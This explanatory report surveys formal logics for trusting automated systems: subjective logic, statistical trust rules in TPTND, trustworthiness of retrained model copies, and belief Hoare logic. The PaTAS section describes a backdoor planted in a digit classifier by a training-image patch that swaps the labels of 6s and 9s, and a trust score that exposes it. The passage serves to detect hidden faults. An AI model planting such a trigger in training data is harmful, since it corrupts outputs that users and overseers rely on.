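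The checks are fast, with a median time of 93 microseconds for a log of 304 events. The tests used synthetic cases and no live language model, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often such a safeguard would block a legitimate renewal or let a stale check through.

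## Trust scores computed from counts of successes and failures

Unlike Genco's logic, *subjective logic*, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced in 1997, grades evidence by how much of it there is. In the version that Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), an agent's *opinion* about a statement consists of four numbers:

- belief (b), the support for the statement;
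- disbelief (d), the support for its negation;
- uncertainty (u), the share that the evidence leaves open; and
- the base rate (a), the probability that the agent would give the statement without any evidence, often 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. The *projected probability*, b + a·u, turns the opinion into an ordinary probability by adding part of the uncertainty to the belief. If the evidence consists of n trials, with r successes and s failures, then

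b = r/(n+2), d = s/(n+2), u = 2/(n+2).

After 98 successful deliveries and 2 failures, a nurse's belief that the robot will make the next delivery is 98/102, about 0.961. Disbelief and uncertainty are both 2/102, about 0.020. With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 99/102, about 0.971.

### Where the formulas come from

The formulas match a standard calculation in statistics. Suppose the nurse starts by treating every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The probability of r successes and s failures is proportional to p<sup>r</sup>(1−p)<sup>s</sup>, so by Bayes' rule the plausibility of each rate after these outcomes is proportional to the same expression. This is a *Beta distribution* with parameters r+1 and s+1. For the robot it is Beta(99, 3), whose mean, 99/102, equals the projected probability.

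For other base rates, the parameters are r + 2a and s + 2(1−a), and the mean is (r+2a)/(r+s+2). This equals b + a·u for every base rate only if b and u have the values above. The 2 acts like two imaginary trials, which the base rate divides between success and failure. A more cautious user could replace it with 20, which would make the robot's projected probability 0.90.

*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) offers a derivation of Jøsang's formulas without the Beta distribution. It requires that belief and disbelief have the same ratio as successes and failures, that belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and that uncertainty is 1 without evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. But other formulas also meet these requirements, such as one in which uncertainty halves with every trial. The match with the Beta distribution is therefore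 the better justification for Jøsang's formulas.

### What the uncertainty value adds

Here are the opinions about four robots, each with a base rate of 0.5:

| Robot | Successes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Erratic | 50 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Short record | 32 | 0 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.971 |
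| Long record | 98 | 2 | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.971 |

The hospital should test the new robot and reject the erratic one, even though both have the same projected probability. Subjective logic distinguishes bad experience from no experience, which Herzig's formulas for distrust and mistrust did not do clearly.

The last two robots also have exactly the same projected probability. But under their Beta distributions, the chance that the true success rate is below 0.90 is about 3% for the robot with the short record and 0.2% for the one with the long record. This difference should matter to a hospital that can tolerate few failures.

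So the uncertainty value adds information only when a probability comes without the number of trials. Herd and Heinemann (2026) use subjective logic for safety assurance in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They agree that the logic doesn't replace probability theory, but value it as a convenient notation that keeps uncertainty visible through a long calculation.

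The logic also doesn't determine how much uncertainty a truster should accept. Jøsang ranks opinions by projected probability and uses uncertainty only to break ties. A robot with 33 successes in 33 runs therefore ranks above one with 98 in 100, because its projected probability is slightly higher (34/35 compared with 99/102), though many hospitals would choose the robot with the longer record.

Even the tie-break, which ranks the less uncertain of two opinions higher when their projected probabilities are equal, has a weak defence. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, although both have a projected probability of 1/3. Jøsang calls this preference rational because the opinion about red contains no uncertainty, but he supports the ranking only by pointing out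 that people in the experiment choose this way.

### Discounting a second-hand opinion

A nurse who has never seen the robot may hear about it from another hospital. *Discounting* weakens the other hospital's opinion according to the nurse's opinion of that hospital as an adviser. If the nurse's opinion of the adviser is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and the adviser's opinion of the robot is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the nurse's opinion of the robot is

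(b₁b₂, b₁d₂, d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂).

If the nurse's opinion of the other hospital is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the hospital's report is based on 98 successes and 2 failures, the nurse's resulting opinion is (0.769, 0.016, 0.216). The projected probability falls from 0.971 to 0.876. As with trust chains without numbers, the nurse's opinion of the other hospital has to be about its advice.

Distrusting an adviser here leads to uncertainty about a claim, never to belief in its opposite. In Jøsang's example, three witnesses each hold a belief of 0.9 in the same claim. The judge trusts the first, distrusts the second and knows almost nothing about the third. After discounting, their testimony supports beliefs of 0.81, 0 and 0.09, which combine to about 0.81. Ignoring distrusted testimony is sensible for most unreliable witnesses, but if a witness always lies, the judge misses the chance to infer that the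 claim is false.

Škorić and colleagues object that discounting mishandles evidence. Converting the nurse's opinion back into counts (r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u) gives about 7.1 successes and 0.15 failures. If the other hospital had watched 10,000 deliveries with the same failure rate, the nurse would still have only 7.8 successes and 0.16 failures. The nurse's opinion of the adviser limits the evidence to the equivalent of eight trials, however many the adviser saw. Škorić and colleagues instead multiply the original counts by a factor. With a factor of 0.8, the nurse would have 78.4 successes and 1.6 failures, and a projected probability of 0.968.

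Which method is better depends on why the nurse has doubts. If the other hospital may have invented its whole record, Jøsang's limit is right, because a longer record would not remove that suspicion. If the record is honest but a fifth of the entries concern a different robot, scaling down the counts makes more sense.

### Fusing opinions

*Fusion*, which Jøsang calls consensus, combines several opinions about the same statement. For two opinions with the same base rate,

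b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/k, d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁)/k, u = u₁u₂/k, where k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂.

This just adds up the counts. If the day shift saw 98 successes and 2 failures, and the night shift saw 45 successes and 5 failures, the fused opinion is the one for 143 successes and 7 failures, (0.941, 0.046, 0.013).

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) call Jøsang's rule illogical in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* They object that the product b₁b₂, which represents agreement between the sources, doesn't contribute directly to the combined belief. It does in Dempster's rule, an older method of combining evidence. If two witnesses each have a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.99 and Jøsang's gives 0.947.

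Jøsang had compared the two rules on this case in 2001 and argued that 0.947 is right if beliefs come from counts. Each opinion corresponds to 18 successes in 18 trials, so together they correspond to 36 successes in 36 trials, which gives a belief of 36/38, or 0.947. This is a good reply when there are counts, but it doesn't apply to an expert's hunch of 0.9 that isn't based on trials.

Dezert and colleagues also note that the conversion between opinions and Beta distributions has changed. An opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) stood for 9 successes in the 1997 version and 18 in the later one. Neither is a mistake, but two programs that exchange opinions must use the same conversion.

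Some other operations are only approximate. If a delivery needs both a working lift and an open door, Jøsang's rule for "and" correctly multiplies the two projected probabilities. But Jøsang concedes that the resulting distribution can differ from the true one, especially when uncertainty is high. So after a long calculation, the uncertainty value may no longer correspond to any real amount of evidence.

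### Counting the same evidence twice

Fusion assumes that the opinions rest on independent evidence. Suppose a new robot makes three successful deliveries, and ten members of staff read about them in the same log. Each should have an uncertainty of 0.4 and a projected probability of 0.8. If a program fuses their ten opinions, it counts the same three deliveries ten times, as 30 successes. The uncertainty drops to 0.06 and the projected probability rises to 0.969, almost as high as for the robot with 98 successes in 100 runs.

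*Averaging fusion*, described in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018), averages the counts instead of adding them. It gives the right answer for the ten readers of one log, but it would discard most of the evidence if each of them had watched three different deliveries. When the evidence partly overlaps, neither adding nor averaging is right, and the only exact solution is to count each delivery in the log once.

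A calculation can also double-count the user's opinion of an adviser. In an example by Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday and reports both results to Alice. Her uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts each report and then fuses them, but 0.449 if she fuses the reports first and then discounts the result. The first method uses her opinion of Bob twice, as if she had two independent reasons to trust him. Subjective logic therefore requires that each opinion appear only once in a calculation, and in some networks of advisers the user must leave out some of the advice to meet this requirement. Škorić and colleagues' own discounting rule gives Alice the same answer in either order.

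Language models face the same problem when they combine several texts that come from one source. A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this on 2,976 artificial cases for which they could calculate the exact answer. In each case, two sources gave three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. What varied was how far the errors within a source were related:

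| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 |

A blanket rule against double counting can discard real evidence, because counting each source once is correct only in the last row. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and this made their answers worse, raising the mean squared distance from the exact probability by 0.044. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated, but it improved them when the reports were copies.

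### Scores for machine-learning components

Herd and Heinemann apply subjective logic to a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The network found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests before deployment, which gives an opinion of (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the test data may be poor.

As the simulated car drives, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones, and otherwise as a success. Simply adding the counts would make the score react very slowly. Two bad frames in ten would lower the original belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves belief to disbelief as soon as failures occur. In their simulation, belief dropped after failures and then slowly recovered.

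A quick alarm is useful in a car, but the penalised score no longer estimates how often the detector finds a cone. Another problem is that the tests counted cones while the monitor counts frames, so a detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would still record only successes. The published procedure also counts a frame without cones as a success, so an empty road raises confidence in the detector. The method treats each group of ten frames as independent, though consecutive groups may show the same cones. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge this assumption and plan to relax it.

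In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) compute opinions inside a neural network. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, but in a third of the training images they added a small patch and swapped the labels of the 6s and 9s. On clean images the network was about equally accurate for 3s (98.0%) and 6s (97.6%), but the trust score was 0.884 for 3s and only 0.503 for 6s. The low score was a sign of a hidden fault, as the network misread 99% of the 6s that carried the patch.

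For this experiment the researchers told the system which data they had corrupted. When it had to estimate the quality of its inputs itself, the gap narrowed to 0.780 versus 0.499. The system counts small corrections to the network during training as positive evidence and large ones as negative, so the score is not a success rate. Someone also has to choose the threshold between small and large. On a breast cancer dataset, two thresholds gave the same kind of network trust scores of 0.62 and 0.88. Jøsang's formulas turn any two counts into an opinion, so the meaning of a score depends entirely on what was counted as a success and what as a failure.

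### When the next trial is unlike the last

The Beta calculation assumes that every trial, past or future, has the same chance of success, so it ignores the order of the results. A robot that failed twice and then made 98 successful deliveries gets the same score as one that made 98 successful deliveries and then failed twice, even though the first may have been repaired since its failures and the second may now need repair.

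The score also ignores the conditions of each trip. Suppose the robot succeeded on all 90 of its daytime trips but only 8 of 10 at night. The combined projected probability is still 0.971, but the separate values are 0.989 by day and 0.75 at night, where the uncertainty is 0.17. A hospital that moved the robot to the night shift based on the combined score would expect more successes than its night record supports.

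Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate opinion for each driving situation. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations. If the system isn't sure which situation it is in, it divides each success or failure among them according to their probability. It can then calculate an overall score by weighting each opinion by how often its situation is likely to occur. A hospital using the method could therefore work out the night-shift score before changing the rota. They apply the method to an object detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving data.

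Finer divisions make the trials in each group more alike but leave fewer of them, so uncertainty rises. Within each situation, the method still assumes a roughly constant failure rate. Herd and Heinemann suggest raising the uncertainty of old evidence as time passes, which would help with gradual wear. A software update is harder to handle because it can suddenly change the robot's success rate. Whether the 98 earlier successes are still relevant then depends on what the update changed, which cannot be inferred from the counts.

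## Trust as the result of a statistical test

Subjective logic turns a record of successes and failures into a score but doesn't set a standard for the score to meet. One alternative is to state in advance how often a system should produce a given output, run it repeatedly, and permit trust if the observed frequency is close enough. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2025) turns this procedure into a rule of inference. Its calculus, TPTND ("trustworthy probabilistic typed natural deduction"), covers any process with uncertain outputs, from a die to a machine-learning classifier. The rule sets a condition that the test results must meet, without mentioning a truster's goals or beliefs, so it comes closer than most of the earlier logics to specifying when someone *should* trust.

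### Expected and observed frequencies

TPTND has three main kinds of judgement. For a die that may show a five, they are:

| Judgement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x : α<sub>a</sub> | In the model, the probability of output α is a | A fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing a five |
| t<sub>n</sub> : α<sub>ã</sub> | In n runs of process t, the expected probability of α is a | In 30 rolls, we expect a five 1/6 of the time |
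| t<sub>n</sub> : α<sub>f</sub> | In n runs of t, α occurred with frequency f | In 30 rolls, we saw 8 fives |

Each judgement depends on a list of assumptions about probabilities. The list Γ describes the intended behaviour, such as a probability of 1/6 for each face of a fair die. The list Δ describes the system under test. If nothing is known about that system, Δ allows each output any probability from 0 to 1. A user can therefore test closed-source software against a public standard.

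The rule for trust compares the two:

from Γ ⊢ x : α<sub>a</sub>, Δ ⊢ u<sub>n</sub> : α<sub>f</sub> and |a − f| ≤ ε(n), infer Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u<sub>n</sub> : α<sub>f</sub>)

Here u is the tested process and ε(n) is a margin that depends on the number of runs. If the difference is larger than ε(n), a matching rule gives UTrust (distrust). With two elimination rules, one may infer from trust that the probability of the output lies between a − ε(n) and a + ε(n), and from distrust that it lies outside this range.

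Suppose someone offers a die for a betting game, and it shows a five in 5 of its first 10 rolls. D'Asaro and colleagues compute an exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of a five, which runs from 0.19 to 0.81. The probability for a fair die, 1/6 or about 0.167, is outside this interval, so the verdict is distrust. The next 20 rolls include 3 fives. The *update* rule pools the two series into 8 fives in 30 rolls, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.46. The new interval contains 1/6, so the verdict changes to trust.

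The example doesn't quite follow the rule. The rule places a margin around the expected probability a, while D'Asaro and colleagues check here whether a lies in an interval around the observed frequency f. The difference affects what one can conclude from trust. For 8 fives in 30 rolls, a common approximation gives a margin of about 0.16. The elimination rule centres this margin on 1/6, so the die's probability of a five must lie between 0.01 and 0.32. Centring it on the observed frequency, as in the example, gives a range of 0.11 to 0.42, which is the better guide. The elimination rule allows a probability of 0.02, although such a die would show eight or more fives in 30 rolls only about once in ten million attempts. It also excludes a probability of 0.4, which fits the data reasonably well.

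### Shortlisting CVs

A more realistic example concerns commercial software that shortlists job applicants. To look for gender bias, D'Asaro and colleagues compare the share of women on the shortlist with the share in the Italian population, which they put at 0.52:

| Women on the shortlist | 95% interval | Contains 0.52? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 | yes | trust |
| 7 of 30 | 0.10 to 0.42 | no | distrust |

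Recomputing the intervals shows that a shortlist of ten passes with 2 to 8 women. D'Asaro and colleagues put the upper limit at 9, but the interval for 9 of 10 starts at 0.555, so it excludes 0.52. Their limits for a shortlist of thirty, 10 and 21, are correct.

A shortlist with 3 women out of 10 passes, but one with 9 out of 30 fails, although both are 30% female. If the software gives each place to a woman with probability 0.3, independently of the other places, it passes about 85% of the time with ten names, 41% with thirty, and less than 1% with a hundred. A vendor who needs a certificate therefore has an incentive to test the software as little as possible.

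The verdict also depends on the population used for comparison. If the expected share of women is 0.7 instead of 0.52, 3 women out of 10 is no longer enough for trust. The general population is a questionable standard for a shortlist, since the software can choose only from those who apply. If women make up a fifth of the applicants and are as well qualified as the men, fair software will shortlist about a fifth women, and a list of thirty will fail the test against the general population about 94% of the time. TPTND makes the standard explicit, so others can challenge it, but someone still has to choose and defend it.

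### Trust after a single roll

Suppose we roll an unknown die once and it shows a five. The exact 95% interval for one success in one trial runs from 0.025 to 1. It contains 1/6, so the die passes the test and we may trust it to be fair. Any other face would have led to the same result. Even after two fives in two rolls, the die passes, because the interval starts at 0.158, just below 1/6. A die with no five on it passes every test of up to 20 rolls and fails only at the 21st.

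Some of these results depend on the choice of interval. If we use the normal approximation and centre the margin on 1/6, then ε(1) is about 0.73, and a single five leads to distrust. But any other face still leads to trust, and the die without a five still passes the test for the first 19 rolls.

A statistical test of this kind is designed to detect evidence against a hypothesis. It may find none because the hypothesis is true, or because there was too little data to show that it is false. Failing to detect a deviation is therefore not evidence of conformity, but the trust rule counts it as such.

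With very large samples, the rule has the opposite fault. If a die shows 17,000 fives in 100,000 rolls, the interval runs from 0.168 to 0.172 and excludes 1/6. The verdict is distrust, even though few gamblers would care about a difference of a third of a percentage point.

D'Asaro and colleagues don't discuss the single roll. They come closest to an answer when they call the margin "domain-specific" and a design choice, so a user could adopt a stricter one. They also accept that the rule can give wrong verdicts, but say the probability is very small and a larger sample can make it as small as one likes.

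A larger sample makes the test less likely to pass a bad system, but not less likely to fail a good one. With only ten names, the shortlisting software with a 0.3 chance of choosing a woman passes 85% of the time. With a 95% interval, a fair die fails about 5% of long tests, however long they are. D'Asaro and colleagues prove that the observed frequency approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows, but the 95% margin shrinks at the same rate as the typical chance variation in the frequency. A fair die checked after every roll forever is certain to fail again and again.

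### Requiring evidence of conformity

*Equivalence testing*, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine acts like the original, reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a tolerance, the largest acceptable deviation. The system passes if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

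Suppose a five may be up to 0.05 more or less probable than 1/6, so that anything from 0.117 to 0.217 is acceptable. The two methods then compare as follows:

| Fives | Rolls | 95% interval | Does it contain 1/6? | Is it within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 1 | yes: trust | partly: undecided |
| 5 | 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 | no: distrust | partly: undecided |
| 0 | 20 | 0 to 0.168 | yes: trust | partly: undecided |
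| 8 | 30 | 0.12 to 0.46 | yes: trust | partly: undecided |
| 50 | 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | no: distrust | no: distrust |
| 60 | 360 | 0.13 to 0.21 | yes: trust | yes: trust |
| 17,000 | 100,000 | 0.168 to 0.172 | no: distrust | yes: trust |

Equivalence testing is inconclusive at both stages of the original die example. After 5 fives in 10 rolls, for example, the true probability of a five could still be 0.2, which is acceptable, or 0.5, which is not.

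By the normal approximation, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n) on either side of the observed frequency f. If f is exactly 1/6, this margin is at most 0.05 once the die has been rolled 214 times. Statisticians often use a 90% interval for equivalence tests, because it already limits the risk of passing an unacceptable system to 5%, and then 151 rolls are enough. Both figures assume that f is exactly 1/6, but most fair dice will show slightly more or fewer fives than expected, which pushes one end of the interval outside the tolerance. For a fair die to pass nine times out of ten with a 95% interval, it needs about 720 rolls. A system that must almost never fail needs a different calculation, because the tolerance is then extremely small.

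TPTND can express part of this repair, because it lets the user choose ε(n). If w(n) is the half-width of the confidence interval, the user can set

ε(n) = 0.05 − w(n).

This margin grows with the number of rolls, while the margin in the published examples shrinks. With fewer than 214 rolls, the growing margin is negative, so no result can lead to trust. But the rule for distrust applies whenever the difference exceeds ε(n), so every die with so few rolls would now count as untrustworthy. The calculus needs a third verdict for insufficient evidence, much as the belief-based logics needed to separate ignorance from distrust.

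### Combining processes

Most systems have several parts, so it would be useful to know when trust in the parts extends to the whole. D'Asaro and colleagues state a theorem about three kinds of step: pairing two independent processes, making one process conditional on another, and applying such a conditional. If the frequency for each part is within some margin of its expected probability, the theorem implies that the frequency for the result is within the same margin of its own expected probability. They exclude steps that add the probabilities of alternatives, where errors can accumulate. For example, if a die rolls fives and sixes each 0.04 too frequently, "five or six" is 0.08 too frequent.

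The theorem is also false for pairs. Suppose a robot needs a working lift and an open door. Each should be available on 80% of trips but is available on 90%, so both frequencies differ from expectation by 0.10. If the two are independent, the expected probability of having both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while the frequencies multiply to 0.81, a difference of 0.17. The proof assumes that the error in a product is never greater than the larger of the two original errors, but in general it can be almost as large as their sum.

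Applying a conditional also multiplies two numbers, and the proof contains the same mistake there. The remaining step records that one process depends on another. It leaves the frequency unchanged, so it preserves the margin.

These errors accumulate quickly. If a system needs ten independent parts, and each works 98% of the time instead of the required 99%, every part is within 0.01 of its target, but the system works about 82% of the time instead of about 90%. An engineer can give each part a tighter margin or test the assembled robot. Testing the assembled robot is safer if the lift and the door share a power supply, because they may fail together, and multiplying their separate frequencies would then give the wrong result.

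### Runs as possible worlds

Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024), in *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations*, use possible worlds to represent runs of a system instead of an agent's beliefs. They combine a theoretical model, which contains the ideal probabilities, with an empirical model, which contains the actual runs and their outputs. A process counts as trustworthy for an output if the output's frequency in the empirical model is acceptably close to its probability in the theoretical model. They show that this semantics characterises TPTND, which gives the calculus the kind of interpretation logicians commonly use for modal logics. They also sketch how to add an operator for an agent's knowledge.

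Trust in this semantics always concerns a particular output. In an example from Kubyshkina and Primiero, a program simulates 18 throws of a die and produces three 3s, one 1 and eight 5s. An ideal die would show each face about three times, so they suggest that the program is trustworthy for 3 but not for 1 or 5.

Their verdict on 1 is stricter than the result of the 95% test. The exact interval for one success in 18 trials runs from 0.001 to 0.27 and contains 1/6. A fair die shows a given face at most once in about 17% of series of 18 throws, so a single 1 is weak evidence of a fault. Eight 5s are much stronger evidence, since the interval for them starts at 0.22, above 1/6.

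Judging each output separately is useful for a classifier that recognises cats well and dogs badly. But if a system has to pass on every output, a trustworthy system is more likely to fail by chance. In a long test with a separate 95% interval for each face, a fair die fails on at least one face about a quarter of the time. To limit this overall risk to 5%, a tester has to use wider intervals for the individual faces or a single test for all six.

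### Copies of a trusted system

Developers often retrain a model after somebody has tested it. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, ask whether the new version inherits the trustworthiness of the old one. They count a system as a copy if its developers have changed either the training data or the learning algorithm. In their fictional example, a bank has a credit-scoring model, M1. It trains M2 on the same data with different settings, and retrains M1 on data from a local branch to get M3.

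Ceragioli and Primiero compare the models using judgements about particular kinds of applicant. For example, a judgement might give a probability of 0.60 that a non-white 27-year-old woman who is married or divorced will receive a loan. They call a copy justifiably, equally, weakly or almost trustworthy, depending on how many of the original's outputs it preserves and how similar the outputs are.

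They also study copies of copies. If every copy gives exactly the same outputs as its predecessor, the last copy matches the original, however long the chain. If the outputs only have to be close, the differences can add up. Suppose the original gives an applicant a probability of 0.60, the first copy gives 0.56, and a copy of that copy gives 0.52. Each copy is within 0.05 of its predecessor, but the last differs from the original by 0.08. Likewise, if each copy preserves at least 90% of its predecessor's outputs, two rounds of copying guarantee only 80% of the original's. A bank should therefore compare each new model with the original as well as with the previous version.

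A faithful copy also preserves the original's faults. M1 performs well overall but discriminates against some groups defined by ethnicity and marital status, and a model that reproduced its outputs exactly would do the same. Ceragioli and Primiero note that, in earlier work on ordinary programs, inexact copies similarly inherit violations of safety requirements but not necessarily compliance with them.

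Kubyshkina and Primiero mention an early version of a tool called BRIO (from "bias, risk and opacity"), which compares a system's behaviour with a reference. They suggest using this strategy on classifiers that predict loan defaults or insurance fraud, to check whether the predictions for a group defined by gender, race or education differ too much from official statistics or from a desired distribution.

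The difference between two probabilities may be a poor measure of bias. If one group's loan approval rate is 30% when it should be 50%, and another's is 1% when it should be 21%, the difference is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the second group has lost almost all access to credit. D'Asaro and colleagues mention a version of their method that uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly the expected distribution predicts the observed one. The divergence is 0.08 for the first group and 0.19 for the second.

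A system may also change while it is running. TPTND assigns each process a fixed probability for each output, as one would for a die, which is less suitable for a program that learns. *A Strongly Normalising System of Dependent Types* (Genco 2026) represents opaque programs as "oracles" whose outputs can depend on the whole program around them. These oracles can therefore imitate learning, and the calculus includes a formal notion of trustworthiness for reasoning about them.

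### Wolves, huskies and two senses of trust

Even if a classifier has passed its tests, a user may have good reason to reject one of its outputs. *Prior to Trust* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2024) describes a classifier that identifies pictures of wolves and has proved trustworthy in tests. It labels two pictures as wolves, but one shows a Siberian husky. Two people who know about the tests see the results. One knows little about dogs and accepts both labels. The other, an expert dog trainer, recognises the husky and rejects its label.

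Petrolo and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing two senses of trust:

- *Trust<sub>1</sub>*: the agent has evidence that the system behaves as the agent expects.
- *Trust<sub>2</sub>*: the agent has trust<sub>1</sub>, and the system's output is compatible with what the agent already believes.

Both people have trust<sub>1</sub> in the classifier, since it can make one mistake and still have a good overall record. Only the person who knows little about dogs has trust<sub>2</sub> when the classifier labels the husky a wolf. Petrolo and colleagues associate trust<sub>1</sub> with frequentist statistics, which treats probability as long-run frequency, and trust<sub>2</sub> with Bayesian statistics, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them on evidence.

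The distinction is useful because deciding to use a system is different from deciding to accept a particular output. A hospital might reasonably buy software that detects skin cancer and still expect its doctors to overrule it sometimes. However, trust<sub>2</sub> shares a weakness with the consistency check in SecureND. People who know less can satisfy it more easily, so the person who can't recognise a husky has trust<sub>2</sub> in a wrong answer.

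The comparison with Bayesian statistics is weaker. Trust<sub>2</sub> depends only on whether an output is compatible with prior beliefs, whereas Bayes' rule weighs the output against them. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of wolves and 10% of huskies as "wolf", and the picture must show one or the other. Someone who initially thinks the two equally likely should be about 90% confident that it shows a wolf after seeing the label "wolf". If the trainer initially gives a wolf a probability of 1%, the label should raise this to about 9%. The trainer still thinks the animal is a husky, but has reason to take a second look. Under the definition of trust<sub>2</sub>, the trainer rejects the label.

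Petrolo and colleagues also say that trust<sub>1</sub> requires a sufficient number of tests. This would presumably rule out trust in a die after one roll, but they don't say how many tests are sufficient.

A more thoroughly Bayesian definition could answer that question directly. It would permit trust when the probability that the system is within the tolerance is high enough, say 95%. Starting, as in the Beta calculation for the delivery robot, from the assumption that every probability of a five is equally plausible, the results for the die would be:

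| Evidence | Probability that the die is within 0.05 of fair |
|---|---|
| 1 five in 1 roll | 3% |
| 8 fives in 30 rolls | 21% |
| 60 fives in 360 rolls | 99% |

Only the last result would permit trust, which agrees with the equivalence test. But the figures depend on the starting assumption that every probability is equally plausible, which is odd for a die because most dice are nearly fair. A gambler who took the die from a sealed casino box could reasonably start by assuming that the probability is most likely close to 1/6, and trust the die after a few rolls. If the same die came from a known cheat, the gambler would need to roll it many more times before trusting it.

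## What a passed test entitles one to believe

Sixty fives in 360 rolls are good evidence that a die is close to fair. But the tester may have been lucky, or somebody may have swapped the die halfway through. The logic in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022) includes such possibilities in the conclusion of a test.

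*Belief Hoare logic* treats a testing procedure as a computer program. It extends a method for proving programs correct that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Judgements have the form

{precondition} program {postcondition}

and mean that if the precondition is true and the program finishes, the postcondition will be true. For example, {x = 1} x := x + 1 {x = 2} is correct. For a statistical test, the precondition describes where the data came from, what the tester believes beforehand and which tests have already run. The postcondition describes what the tester may believe afterwards.

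These tests support a claim A by showing that the data would be improbable if a rival claim, the *null hypothesis*, were true. The trust rule in TPTND works in reverse, because a system passes when the test finds nothing wrong.

### Three ways to explain a result

Suppose a test of A gives a p-value of 0.03. In belief Hoare logic, the tester then has a *statistical belief* in A, which means knowing that at least one of these is true:

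- A is true;
- the sample was unluckily unrepresentative, to a degree that the p-value of 0.03 measures; or
- the data did not meet the test's requirements.

In symbols, this is K(A ∨ unlucky sample ∨ requirements not met), where K means "the tester knows that". The tester knows that at least one of the three holds but could still be wrong about A, because one of the other two may explain the pass instead.

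This description of what a test establishes is accurate but weak. The formula for "unlucky sample" means only that this test, and no other, has run and that its p-value is 0.03. Both facts are on record, so the formula is true whether or not A is. So even a tester who knows that A is false can have a statistical belief in A. For example, if a program for predicting lottery numbers beats chance with a p-value of 0.03, a tester who knows that the draw is random should conclude only that the program was lucky or that something was wrong with the data.

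Kawamoto and colleagues therefore also require a prior belief that A may be true. In terms of possible worlds, A must be true in at least one world that the tester can't rule out. The test is also pointless if the tester already knows that A is true. The prior belief makes the test worth running, but Kawamoto and colleagues note that the derivation doesn't need it.

The prior-belief condition is weak, because it requires only that a claim "may be true." Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 changes to the way it trains a model, and only 10 of them help. If its tests detect 80% of real improvements and have a 5% false positive rate, about 8 real improvements and 50 useless changes will pass. All 58 satisfy the condition, because any of the changes might have helped, but only about 14% of them do. To calculate that percentage, the laboratory needs to know how probable an improvement was beforehand,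 and the logic records only that it was possible.

### Comparing three drugs

Kawamoto and colleagues illustrate the logic with three drugs for blood pressure. Drug 1 combines drugs 2 and 3, and the researchers want to know whether it works better than both. The program is:

1. Test whether the average effects of drugs 1 and 2 differ.
2. If the p-value is below 0.05, test whether the effects of drugs 1 and 3 differ. Otherwise stop.

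The precondition has three parts. The measurements for each drug are random samples from a normal distribution with a known spread, the tester believes that drug 1 may differ from both of the others, and no test has run before. The postcondition is that if the first test supports a difference at the 5% level, the tester has a statistical belief that drug 1 differs from both drugs, with a p-value no greater than the smaller of the two. (Strictly, these tests look for a difference in either direction, so "differs" could also mean "works worse".)

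Suppose 50 patients take each of three drugs, the standard deviation is 10 points, and the average reductions are 12.0, 6.6 and 7.6 points for drugs 1, 2 and 3. The test statistic is the difference between two averages divided by 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50), which equals 2. The statistic is 2.7 for drugs 1 and 2 (p = 0.007) and 2.2 for drugs 1 and 3 (p = 0.028). The logic's bound for the joint claim is 0.007.

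That bound is too low. The standard method for a joint claim, the *intersection-union* rule, takes the larger p-value, 0.028. Kawamoto and colleagues calculate the probability of results this extreme in both tests under the null hypothesis that drug 1 is the same as both drug 2 and drug 3, which can't exceed the smaller p-value. But "drug 1 differs from both" is also false if drug 1 is the same as just one of them, and the intersection-union rule covers that case. For example, if drug 1 is the same as drug 2, the p-value for that comparison will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, so the larger of the two p-values will be too.

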